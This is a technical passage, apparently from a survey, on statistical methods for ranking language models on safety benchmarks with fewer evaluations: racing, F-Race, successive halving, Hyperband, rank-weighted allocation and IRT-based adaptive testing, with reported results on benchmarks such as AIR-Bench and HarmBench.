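The test for whether A is safer than B tracks the money of an imaginary gambler, who starts with one unit and bets a fixed fraction of the current total on A at every item. If that fraction is a half, the money grows by half when only A is safe, halves when only B is safe, and stays the same when they agree. If A is no safer than B, these bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every item and declare A safer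 as soon as the money reaches 20 units. In practice, the method averages the money of five gamblers who bet different fractions, because the best fraction depends on the unknown gap in safety between A and B.

On a finite benchmark, the method also accounts for the number of items left. If A leads by 15 items with 100 to go, B can only catch up if the remaining items favour B by an average of 0.15 per item. The method settles its bets against that figure instead of zero, so even an item on which A and B agree counts as evidence for A.

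This method needs fewer items than the intervals in the table. Suppose A's 40 wins and B's 20 are spread evenly through the 1,000 items. The gamblers' average reaches 20 units after about 575 items. With ten models, the evaluator must allow for 90 directed comparisons, which raises the threshold to 1,800 units. The average reaches that threshold after about 770 items, compared with 986 for Serfling's bound. For a ten-point gap, where only A is safe on 12% of items and only B is safe on 2%, it takes about 220 items instead of 722.

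Dropping models doesn't weaken the guarantee. The method freezes a dropped model's bets at their current value and never brings the model back. Khosravi and Huo tested the method on stored results for 395 language models. Deciding whether each model belonged in the top three on the academic test MMLU took 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most of the models were far from the top. For the 20 best models alone, it took 31%.

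Ordering those 20 models completely was slower. Halfway through MMLU, the method had settled half of the pairs. It had settled 17% on the truthfulness benchmark TruthfulQA and none on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The method made no false claims in any of these runs, so its caution increased the number of items needed without reducing accuracy.

### F-Race

Birattari, Stützle and colleagues, in *A Racing Algorithm for Configuring Metaheuristics* (2002), proposed F-Race, which compares candidates' ranks instead of their scores. They wanted to tune the settings of an algorithm for finding short delivery routes, and route lengths vary so much from map to map that differences between maps can hide differences between settings. Ranking the settings within each map removes this problem.

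In a benchmark, each item plays the part of a map. F-Race ranks the *m* surviving models on every item, giving tied models the average of the places they share, and adds up each model's ranks. If *r*<sub>ij</sub> is model *j*'s rank on item *i* and *R*<sub>j</sub> is its total over *n* items, the Friedman test computes

T = (m − 1) Σ<sub>j</sub>(R<sub>j</sub> − n(m + 1)/2)² / (Σ<sub>i</sub>Σ<sub>j</sub> r<sub>ij</sub>² − nm(m + 1)²/4).

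*T* is large when some models keep ranking above others. If *T* exceeds the threshold for a 5% test, F-Race compares the best model with each of the others and drops those significantly worse. Otherwise, every model goes on to the next item.

On items scored 0 or 1, the ranks carry the same information as the scores. If seven of ten models are safe on an item, they share rank 4 and the other three share rank 9. The two ranks differ by *m*/2 however many models are safe, so the rank totals order the models the same way as their safety scores do. With two models, *T* reduces to (a − b)²/(a + b), where *a* is the number of items on which only the first model is safe and *b* is the number on which only the second is.

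With graded scores, however, F-Race can drop the model with the higher average. Suppose model X scores 0.6 on nine items in ten and 0 on the tenth, while model Y scores 0.5 on the nine and 1 on the tenth. Y has the higher average, 0.55 against 0.54, but X ranks first on 90% of the items, so F-Race would eventually drop Y. The statistical test itself causes this systematic reversal, even though the items are a fair sample.

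F-Race also doesn't bound the total chance of dropping the best model at some point in the race. Its 5% level is approximate and applies to a single step, but F-Race repeats the test after every item without correcting for the repetition. It also doesn't correct for the number of later comparisons with the model that ranks best so far.

In return, F-Race eliminates candidates quickly. Birattari and colleagues started with 256 settings and enough computing time to try each on five maps. When time ran out, F-Race had an average of 7.9 settings left and had tested them on 78 maps. A race using ordinary paired *t*-tests had 31 left, tested on 18 maps. When the *t*-tests were corrected for multiple comparisons, 254 settings remained. F-Race's final choices were significantly better than those of both *t*-test races, and the researchers could not distinguish them from the choices of a full comparison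 that used about 15 times as much computing.

An evaluator looking for one good setting can accept that trade, because dropping the best of several near-equals does little harm. It does more harm when the evaluator is publishing a safety ranking. Some tuning software still uses the approach, including the software that López-Ibáñez, Dubois-Lacoste and colleagues (2016) describe in *The irace package*. Zouhar and colleagues describe a similar policy for ranking language models, called P-value Rejects. It monitors the significance of pairwise differences and drops clearly inferior models without waiting for fixed rounds.

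### What a race takes for granted

All these races treat the items run so far as a random sample of the whole benchmark. If a benchmark lists its weapons prompts first and an evaluator runs it in that order, the intervals will narrow around each model's score on weapons prompts, and a model that is weak there may be dropped before it is tested on other topics. Khosravi and Huo's guarantee requires the evaluator to draw one random order before the race and use it for every model. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes that early stopping can give different results from run to run, and recording the random seed helps with this too.

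Hsu and Shekhar compared random choice with several adaptive rules that use earlier models' results to choose a new model's next question. Random choice sometimes narrowed the interval faster than the adaptive rules.

The surviving models must also take the same items for the paired comparisons to be valid. After dropping a model, the evaluator can compare it with the others only on the items it took. If two models drop out after 200 and 210 items, the evaluator knows both are behind the leader but may have no good evidence about which of the two is safer.

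A race estimates each model's plain average over the items in its pool. Some benchmarks instead average their category scores, so a category with 20 items counts as much as one with 200. A race for that kind of ranking has to weight the items accordingly. The guarantee covers only the items in the race's pool, so a race on a shortened benchmark limits chance reversals but not systematic ones.

### Stopping on pairwise confidence

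Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, give up the shared items. Their method combines early stopping with adaptive testing, so each model gets the items that are most informative about its own ability. It estimates each model's ability θ with a one-parameter version of IRT, extended to graded scores, and computes the probability that model *i* is better than model *j* as

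Φ( (θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub>) / √(SE<sub>i</sub>² + SE<sub>j</sub>²) ),

where SE is the standard error of each estimate. Testing stops when every pair of neighbours in the ranking is clearly ordered at the 95% confidence level, or when the budget runs out. Until then the method picks a model from an unsettled pair, preferring models that are cheap to run and whose ability is still uncertain. Pairs that remain unsettled at the end count as ties.

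The experiments used five datasets: summaries of biomedical articles (BioLaySumm), summaries of government reports (GovReport), open-ended questions that invite false answers (TruthfulQA), Turkish-to-English translation (FLORES) and detection of personal information in documents (Nemotron-PII). Several datasets had more than one scoring method, which made nine combinations of dataset and method. None of the nine measures refusals or dangerous capabilities. The researchers ranked 21 models four at a time, using the other 17 to estimate each item's difficulty.

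With about 2% of the items, the method's rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.75 with the ranking from all items, compared with 0.62 for random items at the same cost. For four models, 0.75 means that on average slightly less than one of the six pairs is in the wrong order. To measure the effect of stopping early, the researchers also gave every model as many items as the most-tested model in its group had received, which raised τ to 0.78. Stopping early therefore used 32% fewer items and cost 39% less, but lowered τ by 0.03.

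Most of that loss came from one scoring method for translation, where τ fell from 0.87 to 0.67. The shorter test did slightly better on three of the nine combinations, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths are mostly noise. Early stopping may also account for less of the saving than the 32% implies. The budget averaged 20 items per model, but the stopping rule would have needed roughly 30 to 100, so many runs must have ended because the budget ran out. Much of the saving probably came from giving some models fewer items than others.

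The confidence figures were more useful than the raw ranking. When the method declared one model better than another, it agreed with the full evaluation 99% of the time. It was cautious, calling 51% of pairs ties when the full evaluation found 26%. But the 95% level applies to each pair separately, so Balkır and colleagues calculate that with five equally good models, the chance of at least one false ordering would be about 18%. The method also applies the same threshold at every check, without correcting for repeated testing.

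Estimating the item difficulties beforehand took the equivalent of 68 full evaluations per dataset, because each of the 17 models ran at four temperature settings. The method reduces total testing only after about 70 new evaluations. It also assumes that items that were hard for the earlier models will be hard for the new ones. To test this, the researchers estimated difficulty from only OpenAI, Llama and Gemini models, then ranked a Mistral, a Qwen and an Amazon Nova model. The average τ was 0.76, against 0.58 for randomly chosen items.

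A fixed subset of the items that best separated the earlier models averaged a τ of 0.63. It ranked the three new models perfectly on five of the nine combinations but nearly reversed them on both versions of TruthfulQA, with τ values of −0.27 and −0.33. The adaptive method scored 0.57 and 0.87 on those two versions. This is encouraging for adaptive testing, but all nine combinations rank the same three models, so a single swapped pair lowers τ from 1 to 0.33.

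## How does successive halving spend a fixed budget?

In successive halving, the evaluator chooses the total number of calls in advance, where one call is one model answering one item. The method finishes within that budget and leaves a single model, however weak the evidence for that model is. A race can use as many calls as the full benchmark, and the evaluator learns the total only at the end.

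### The algorithm

Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced the method, which they called Sequential Halving. With *n* models and a budget of *T* calls, it runs log₂ *n* rounds and gives every round the same number of calls:

1. Divide the round's calls equally among the surviving models, and spend them on new random items.
2. Rank the survivors by their average scores.
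3. Drop the worse half.
4. Repeat until one model is left.

Suppose an evaluator has 16 models, a benchmark of 1,000 items and a budget of 3,200 calls. Successive halving divides the calls into four rounds of 800. In each round, the evaluator runs all the surviving models on the same items and includes the items from earlier rounds in their averages.

| Round | Models | New items each | Items so far | Calls |
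|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 50 | 50 | 800 |
| 2 | 8 | 100 | 150 | 800 |
| 3 | 4 | 200 | 350 | 800 |
| 4 | 2 | 400 | 750 | 800 |

Scoring every model on every item would take 16,000 calls, and halving takes 80% fewer. It scores the last two models on three quarters of the benchmark but half of the models on only a twentieth of it.

The evaluator needs to check the scores only four times, so all the calls in a round can run in parallel. *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm* (2024) gives theoretical evidence that making calls in fixed-size batches doesn't degrade the method under practical conditions.

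### How often it finds the safest model

Number the models from the safest down, and let Δ<sub>i</sub> be the gap between the safest model and model *i*. Karnin and colleagues summarize the difficulty of the problem in one number:

H₂ = max over *i* ≥ 2 of *i* / Δ<sub>i</sub>².

Telling the safest model from model *i* takes a number of items proportional to 1/Δ<sub>i</sub>², and about *i* models are still taking items when this has to happen. H₂ is the largest of these products. The chance of ending with the wrong model is then at most

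3 log₂ *n* × exp( −T / (8 H₂ log₂ *n*) ).

Halving the gap at the top can quadruple H₂, and the budget has to quadruple with it.

The bound is a very loose limit on the actual risk. If the 16 models are one point apart, from 95% down to 80%, H₂ is 2/0.01², or 20,000, based on the second model. With 3,200 calls the bound is about 11.9, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering it to 5% would take about 3.5 million calls.

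Combining the argument behind the bound with the normal approximation used earlier for random subsets gives a better answer. We again assume that in every pair, the worse model is safe and the better one unsafe on 2% of the items. To drop out in round one, the safest model must fall behind eight others. Only five models are within five points of it, so at least three of those eight must be six or more points less safe. After 50 items, the expected number of such models ahead of it is 0.28, so the chance that three or more are ahead is at most 0.28/3, or about 9%. The same reasoning gives chances of at most 5%, 3% and 1% for the later rounds.

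Halving therefore misses the safest model at most about 18% of the time. If the evaluator instead divides the 3,200 calls equally, each model answers 200 items, and the second-safest model alone beats the safest 24% of the time.

Many evaluators would accept a model nearly as safe as the best one. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) bounds the chance that the winner is less safe than the best model by more than a chosen margin ε. The bound depends on ε and the number of models, so a near tie at the top doesn't loosen it.

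### The order below the winner

None of these guarantees covers the order of the other 15 models. The eight models eliminated in round one take only 50 items each. With the same one-point spacing, ranking the eight least safe models on 50 items each misorders an average of 6.4 of their 28 pairs (counting each tie as half an error), for a Kendall's τ of about 0.54. Equal division misorders 2.5 of those pairs, for a τ of about 0.82.

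These reversals are due to chance, and more items would correct them, but halving uses those items on the models that remain. The last two models use 1,500 of the 3,200 calls, while the eight dropped first use 400 between them. An evaluator who publishes the results should probably report groups (first, second, third to fourth, fifth to eighth, and ninth to sixteenth) without ranking the models within the larger groups. Models near a boundary can still land in the wrong group. The eighth and ninth models are one point apart, and 50 items put such a pair in the wrong order 37% of the time.

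To find the least safe model, the evaluator can drop the safer half each time. The same bound then applies, with gaps measured from the lowest score. Finding the least safe model can be far easier than finding the safest. If 15 models score from 81% to 95% and one scores 61%, H₂ is about 138 for finding the least safe model and 20,000 for finding the safest.

An evaluator who wants to find both the safest and the least safe models can use the same first round for both searches. After every model has taken 50 items, the upper eight continue as before, and the lower eight go through three rounds that each drop the safer half. This takes 5,600 calls instead of 6,400 for two separate runs. An evaluator who only needs a shortlist can stop a single run after two rounds, with four models left and half that run's budget unused.

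A full ranking needs a different plan, because near ties can occur anywhere in the list and halving gives fewer test items to the models it drops early. Dividing the items equally among the models is the natural choice if the evaluator doesn't know where the near ties are. An evaluator who can adjust the plan during testing should give more items to neighbouring models whose order is still uncertain, as Balkır and colleagues do.

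### Successive Rejects

Successive Rejects is an older fixed-budget method that drops one model at a time, so 16 models require 15 phases. With the same 3,200 calls, the first model dropped has been tested on 70 items and the final two on 553 each. Because this method drops models more gradually than halving, a model that starts badly has more chances to recover, but the finalists get less testing.

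Successive halving and Successive Rejects have similar theoretical guarantees. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) bounds the error of Successive Rejects at order exp(−T/(log(*n*) H₂)) and proves that no method can improve on this by more than constants on every problem. *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2023) reports that methods that eliminate models in phases, as these two do, have the best guarantees for particular sets of gaps and do better in numerical tests. It also describes a variant whose error is provably lower than the paper's own improved bound for Successive Rejects.

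In practice, successive halving and Successive Rejects differ in how often the evaluator has to stop and wait for scores. Both methods need every surviving model's scores before each cut, and 16 models require 15 cuts under Successive Rejects but four under halving.

### Fixed cost or fixed risk

Unlike a race, successive halving fixes the total number of evaluations in advance but does not limit the risk of error. Given 16 equally safe models, it would drop eight after 50 items and eventually select a winner, and the result would not show that the choice was arbitrary.

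The evaluator can check the last comparison, but not the earlier eliminations, with an ordinary paired interval computed only on the 400 new items in round four. The interval is valid for the two finalists because those items played no part in choosing them. For models one point apart, it extends about two points on either side, which is too wide to determine their order.

The 2016 lower bound shows that, on some problems, an evaluator with a fixed budget who doesn't know the gaps in advance needs more calls by a factor of about log *n*. A race avoids this increase. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the increase never exceeds logarithmic factors, by giving a procedure that turns any method with a fixed risk into one with a fixed budget. An evaluator can therefore choose between a fixed budget and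 a fixed risk on practical grounds, such as whether they have a firm spending limit or have to defend a claim about which model is safest.

### When scores settle at an unknown rate

The bounds above assume that items are drawn at random. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, analyse the same algorithm without that assumption. They wanted to stop unpromising training runs early. A model's error during training follows a curve that eventually levels off at an unknown point, so the error partway through is not a random sample of the final error.

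Their analysis assumes only that each candidate's score approaches some final value. Around that value they draw an envelope, the largest distance by which the score can still be off after *t* steps. Two candidates are certain to be in the right order once both envelopes are narrower than half the gap between their final values. Let *t*<sub>i</sub> be the number of steps after which this holds for the best candidate and candidate *i*, using the widest envelope for all of them. Halving is then certain to return the best candidate if the budget exceeds

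2 log₂ *n* × max over *i* of *i*(1 + *t*<sub>i</sub>).

This result involves no probability, and the evaluator can run the algorithm without knowing the envelopes. But without knowing them, the evaluator can't tell whether the budget was large enough. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that in this setting nobody can ever verify that a candidate is the best, or even rule one out.

Equal division can need as many as *n* × *t*₂ steps, because it tests every candidate as much as the closest rival requires. For evenly spaced final values and envelopes that shrink roughly as 1/*t*, halving needs about 4*n* log₂ *n* steps and equal division about *n*². These are equal at 16 candidates, and at 256 halving needs an eighth as many steps. If the budget is too small for either guarantee, the limit on how far halving's choice can fall short is only moderately worse than the limit for equal division.

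A benchmark run in its listed order fits this setting, since each model's running average must reach its full-benchmark score at the last item, but the average can take a long time to get close. Suppose a model passes 80% of the first 500 items and all of the last 500. Its average stays near 80% for the first half, then climbs to 90%, coming within one point of that only at item 910. Guaranteeing the order of two models two points apart could take that long, and halving makes its first cut at item 50. Requiring both averages to be within one point is stricter than necessary when the models share items, because errors in the same direction cancel. Shuffling the items, which a race needs anyway, removes most of the problem.

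### Hedging with Hyperband

The evaluator must also choose how many models, *n*, to start with. A fixed budget *B* can cover many models on a few items each or a few models on many items. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) calls this the "*n* versus *B*/*n*" problem. Starting with many models is better when a few items are enough to identify the bad ones, and starting with few is better when the models' scores are close.

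Hyperband tries several starting points and gives each about the same budget. Each run of halving is a bracket, and by default it keeps the best third of the candidates after each round instead of the best half. If the smallest step is 10 items and no model takes more than 810, the brackets start like this:

| Bracket | Models at the start | Items each in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 10 |
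| 2 | 34 | 30 |
| 3 | 15 | 90 |
| 4 | 8 | 270 |
| 5 | 5 | 810 |

The first bracket drops 54 models after 10 items. The last bracket drops none early and tests all five of its models in full. Together, the brackets require about five times as much testing as a single bracket, but they remove the need to guess the right starting point.

Each bracket draws its own candidates from a large supply of settings, so the method suits an evaluator searching a large pool of models better than one comparing a fixed list of 16. A randomly ordered benchmark also needs less hedging than a training run. Li and colleagues treat scoring on a growing random subset as an ordinary random-sampling problem, in which the errors shrink at a known rate and only the gaps between models are unknown.

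Hyperband returns the candidate with the best score seen at any point, a rule that needs changing for benchmarks. If 81 models took 10 items each, several would probably score 10 out of 10 by luck, and one of them could beat a model that scored 95% on 810 items. An evaluator should compare only the models that reached the full 810.

### A search through 2,000 models

Nobody seems to have published a test of successive halving on a safety benchmark. The tests on language models measure other abilities. For example, *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) uses halving to choose adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialize a model for a task. Halving takes less than half the computation of testing every adapter in full.

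Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, ran a much larger comparison. They tested more than 2,000 versions of four open-weight models on 2,500 questions in mathematics, coding, science and general knowledge. The versions of each original model formed one pool of 280 to 650 models. They ran each search method 100 times per pool and recorded the true rank of the one model it returned, with 1 being the best in the pool. This rank does not measure how well a method orders the other models.

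This table averages their results over the four pools:

| Calls per model (average) | Equal division | Successive Rejects | Sequential Halving | Kahana and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 147.9 | 105.0 | 55.7 | 11.3 |
| 25 | 107.3 | 76.7 | 37.7 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 76.4 | 67.5 | 27.1 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 56.2 | 50.9 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 35.2 | 41.0 | 5.0 | 1.4 |

Sequential Halving beat Successive Rejects at every budget in all four pools. At 200 calls per model, Successive Rejects did worse on average than equal division, which the theory gives no reason to expect.

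The researchers' own method is Sequential Halving with two changes. All the surviving models answer the same questions, whereas the standard version in the table draws separate questions for each model. The new schedule uses 60% of the budget in the first round and then cuts the pool to 100 models at once. At 50 calls per model, sharing questions alone improved standard halving's average rank from 27.1 to 10.2, and adding the new schedule improved it to 2.9. At 10 calls per model, nearly all the improvement came from the schedule, and sharing questions didn't consistently help once the schedule was in place.

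Ranks exaggerate the differences between the methods because dozens of models were nearly tied at the top. In the largest pool, at 50 calls per model, Sequential Halving's choice had an average rank of 29.6 but answered 78.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 79.1% for the best model.

The sharp first cut works because most of the uploaded models are poor. In every pool, the great majority were more than 10% worse than the best model, a gap large enough to detect with a few questions. A safety leaderboard of recent models from major developers has no such group of weak models, so the same cut would be much riskier there.

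### Giving each model items according to its rank

Zouhar and colleagues consider the whole ranking instead of only the winner. They first prove that finding the best allocation is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. This holds even if the evaluator already has every score and only has to pick which cells to keep within a budget so that the averages best reproduce the full ranking.

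The proof encodes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Each item becomes a group of models in which one model's average rises above its rivals' only if it gets a specific number of extra evaluations. That number represents the item's weight, and the number of rivals represents its value. Finding the best allocation of evaluations would therefore solve the knapsack problem. The proof uses scores constructed to make allocation hard, so it doesn't rule out good approximate rules.

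Their own rule follows from the square-root result described in the first section. They give each place in the ranking a weight of 1/rank², so the number of items a model gets should be proportional to 1/rank. The evaluator tests every model on five items, then repeatedly draws a model with probability proportional to 1/rank in the current order and gives it its next item. With 16 models and 3,200 calls, and if the estimated order is right throughout, the methods would allocate items roughly as follows:

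| True rank | Equal division | Halving | Successive Rejects | By 1/rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 750 | 553 | 947 |
| 2 | 200 | 750 | 553 | 473 |
| 4 | 200 | 350 | 277 | 237 |
| 8 | 200 | 150 | 139 | 118 |
| 16 | 200 | 50 | 70 | 59 |

The last two columns are similar apart from the top place. The main difference is that the 1/rank rule never drops a model permanently. A safe model with an unlucky start keeps getting items and can move back up, and with enough random items the ranking converges on the right one. The evaluator also doesn't have to fix the budget in advance.

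Zouhar and colleagues tested these rules on human ratings of machine translation from 37 campaigns, which averaged 15 systems and 570 items each. They measured agreement with the full ranking using three versions of Kendall's τ, weighted towards the top places, unweighted, and weighted towards the bottom.

| Method | Top-weighted τ | Plain τ | Bottom-weighted τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 0.924 | 0.892 | 0.920 |
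| Successive halving | 0.937 | 0.834 | 0.854 |
| Successive Rejects | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.879 |
| By 1/rank | 0.951 | 0.885 | 0.897 |
| By 1/rank, counted from the bottom | 0.874 | 0.872 | 0.922 |

Halving ordered the top of the list better than equal division did, but the rest considerably worse. If ties are rare, halving's plain τ of 0.834 means that about nine of the 105 pairs among 15 systems are in the wrong order, compared with about six for equal division. The 1/rank rule lost much less accuracy on the full list than halving did, and it also ordered the top better. A more elaborate rule chooses the model whose next item should most increase confidence in the ranking. It scored 0.950 at the top, no better than the 1/rank rule.

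Reversing the rule to concentrate on the worst systems raised the bottom-weighted τ only from 0.920 to 0.922. An evaluator looking for the least safe models might therefore gain little over dividing the budget equally. However, the bottom-weighted measure uses gentler weights than the top-weighted one, which leaves less to gain.

Successive Rejects beat halving here but lost to it in Kahana and colleagues' search, which may be because the pools differed. Halving quickly frees the budget for the few good models when there are hundreds of mostly weak ones, but dropping seven or eight of 15 competitive translation systems at once is more likely to discard a good one. A comparison of leading models on safety looks more like the translation campaigns, though safety items are usually scored pass or fail instead of graded. In simulated pass-or-fail data with 50 models and 500 items, the top-weighted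 τ was 0.979 for the 1/rank rule, 0.961 for Successive Rejects and 0.938 for equal division.

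## How small can a safety benchmark become and still give nearly the same ranking?

Racing and successive halving save calls by dropping models, and both draw their items at random. An evaluator can also keep every model and look for the items that separate the models best. On some safety benchmarks, a few well-chosen items give nearly the same ranking as the full benchmark, and in one case six items out of 5,694 were enough. On other benchmarks, randomly drawn items do as well as chosen ones or better.

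### How much one item is worth

IRT measures an item's usefulness by its Fisher information, which is how much one response adds to the precision of a model's estimated ability. In the two-parameter model it is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P),

where P is the chance that a model of ability θ responds safely. P(1 − P) is largest when P is a half, so an item is most informative about models whose ability matches its difficulty. Its information there is a²/4.

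For a model with θ = 0, an item with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 has an information of 1. If *a* is 0.5 instead, the information is 0.0625, so it takes 16 such items to provide as much information as the first. An item with *a* = 2 and *b* = 2 discriminates as sharply as the first, but its information is only 0.07 because the model almost always fails it.

Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the estimated ability is about

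SE = 1/√(1 + ΣI).

The 1 comes from assuming beforehand that abilities follow a standard normal distribution. Reducing the standard error to 0.30 takes 10 items of the first kind or 160 of the weakly discriminating items.

To use this, the evaluator needs *a* and *b* for every item, which requires first running a group of calibration models on the whole benchmark. With a small group, the fit exaggerates the discrimination of the best items. If all the safer calibration models pass an item and all the others fail it, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this exaggeration on AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests. They picked the 25 most discriminating items using half their models, then re-estimated those items using the other half. The items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench.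 Adding priors that pull extreme values towards the ordinary range raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used simulations to compare four estimation tools under 18,000 conditions. The classical tools could become too slow for large benchmarks, while the faster ones could give unreliable rankings when there were few models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

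### One subset for all the models

The simplest fixed subset keeps the items with the most information summed over the calibration models. Spagliardi and colleagues found this the weakest of their IRT methods, probably because summing favours items that suit the largest cluster of models over items that suit the rest. A better method adds one item at a time, choosing whichever most reduces the total of the models' standard errors. Ignoring the prior, raising a model's information from 1 to 2 cuts its standard error from 1 to 0.71, while raising it from 10 to 11 cuts it only from 0.32 to 0.30, so this method favours items that help with the models measured least precisely so far. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of human-written attempts to provoke harmful answers, 51 items chosen by the simple sum gave a ρ of 0.68 with the full ranking, and 51 chosen one at a time gave 0.87.

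Two other methods don't use IRT. Anchor Points groups items that the same models tend to pass and fail, keeps one item from each group, and weights it by the group's size. DISCO keeps the items on which models disagree most. With pass-or-fail scores, these are the items with pass rates near 50%, whether or not the safer models are the ones passing.

On a fixed subset, the ability ranking turns out to be quite simple. The estimate that Spagliardi and colleagues compute is the θ that solves

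θ + Σ a<sub>j</sub>P<sub>j</sub>(θ) = Σ a<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>,

where *x*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the model was safe on item *j* and 0 if not. The left side rises with θ and is the same function for every model that takes the same items. So whichever model has the larger sum on the right gets the higher ability. In other words, ranking by ability is ranking by a weighted safety score, with each item's discrimination as its weight. The difficulties have no effect on the order, and an error in them can't reverse a pair.

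The weights can. In the six-item table near the start, model A beats model B on items 3 and 4, and B beats A on item 5. If item 5 discriminates more than items 3 and 4 put together, B comes out ahead on ability even with all six items in use. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, found that 23–31% of more than 3,000 models moved over ten places when ability replaced accuracy. They count this as a gain in precision, but an evaluator trying to reproduce the full-benchmark order would count it as error. (It is a small one, since ten places is about 0.3% of a list that long.)

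### Different items for each model

No fixed subset can suit very safe and very unsafe models equally well. Adaptive testing chooses each model's items separately:

1. Start every model at θ = 0.
2. Give it the unused item with the most information at its current θ.
3. Estimate θ again from all its responses so far.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out or the standard error is small enough.

Suppose every item has *a* = 2 and the difficulties are half a unit apart. The first item has *b* = 0. If a model passes it, the model's θ estimate rises to 0.52 and the next item has *b* = 0.5. Passing that item raises the estimate to 0.90, and failing it lowers the estimate to 0.16. If the model fails the first item, its estimate drops to −0.52 and the next item has *b* = −0.5.

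Adaptive testing gives each model items it has about an even chance of passing. If the benchmark has enough items at every difficulty level, a very safe model and a mediocre one will both pass about half of theirs, so their pass rates give almost no information about which is safer. The ranking depends instead on the items' fitted difficulties, which put the two sets of items on one scale. If the items that only one model took are all half a unit easier than estimated, that model's ability will be overestimated by roughly half a unit, and adding more items with the same error won't correct it. If both models took the same items, this error wouldn't change their order.

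*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) developed the version of this loop that researchers later applied to safety. The team calibrated it on 102 models and tested it on checkpoints from six training runs, to measure how well a checkpoint's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same ability. With ten random items, the prediction was off by 20.0 places on average. Scoring checkpoints by estimated ability instead of accuracy on those items reduced the error to 14.1 places, and also choosing the items adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 items, the three errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3 places, so most of the advantage had disappeared.

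Adaptive selection also rarely picked mislabelled questions, because a question with a wrong answer key usually does a poor job of separating stronger models from weaker ones. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while an adaptive set contained 0.01.

### Six safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues applied the method to six safety benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models on each. They held out ten models at random, calibrated on the others, and measured how well a short test reproduced the order of the ten, averaging over 70 to 100 splits. This table gives the smallest test size they tried at which the adaptive method reached a ρ of 0.90. The method never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so that row gives the largest size they tried.

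| Benchmark | Models | All items | Items used | Adaptive ρ | Best greedy fixed subset ρ | Random ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
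| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

(The greedy fixed subsets are those built one item at a time, with or without a rule that spreads the items over four levels of difficulty.)

An adaptive test of six items cuts AIR-Bench by 99.9%, but 38 randomly chosen items already cut it by 99.3%, with a ρ of 0.93. The random test also needs no calibration, whereas the adaptive one needs full results from 72 models, or about 410,000 responses. Spagliardi and colleagues could download these, but an evaluator who had to collect them would need to test nearly 13,000 more models, saving 32 items on each, before the adaptive test required fewer responses overall than the random one. Six items can also cover at most six of the benchmark's 314 risk categories, so the short test can reproduce the overall order while giving almost no information about where a model is unsafe.

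Careful selection helps most on Anthropic Red Team, where 67 of the 77 models score above 95%. A random set of 51 items consists mostly of prompts that nearly every model handles safely, so it gives many models almost the same score. The adaptive method is designed to select prompts that some models fail. Random selection still reaches a ρ of 0.96 with 260 items.

Spagliardi and colleagues add that ability (θ) separates these high-scoring models better than the safety score does, since models scoring 95.7% and 99.9% differ by nearly five units of θ. The gap is that large mostly because the θ scale stretches differences near the top. The data are still 43 failures for one model and one for the other, and converting scores to θ doesn't make the order of two models with one and two failures any more certain.

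On HarmBench, choosing items brought no advantage, possibly because the benchmark measures several things. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, fitted IRT models to the responses of 81 models and measured how well each predicted held-out responses, using log-loss (lower is better). The two-parameter model with one ability scored 0.470. Giving each of the 81 models three abilities, for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, lowered this to 0.258. The best one-ability version, which adds a minimum chance of passing each item, scored 0.322. Fisher information computed from a single ability therefore can't be a very good guide to the value of items like these.

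### What went wrong on SafetyBench

SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test covering seven categories of safety. At 19 items, the IRT methods had a ρ of about 0.71, compared with 0.46 for random selection. At 68 items, the adaptive method and random selection both had a ρ of 0.70. Random selection passed 0.90 at about 556 items and reached 0.97 at 3,000, while the adaptive method had reached only 0.82.

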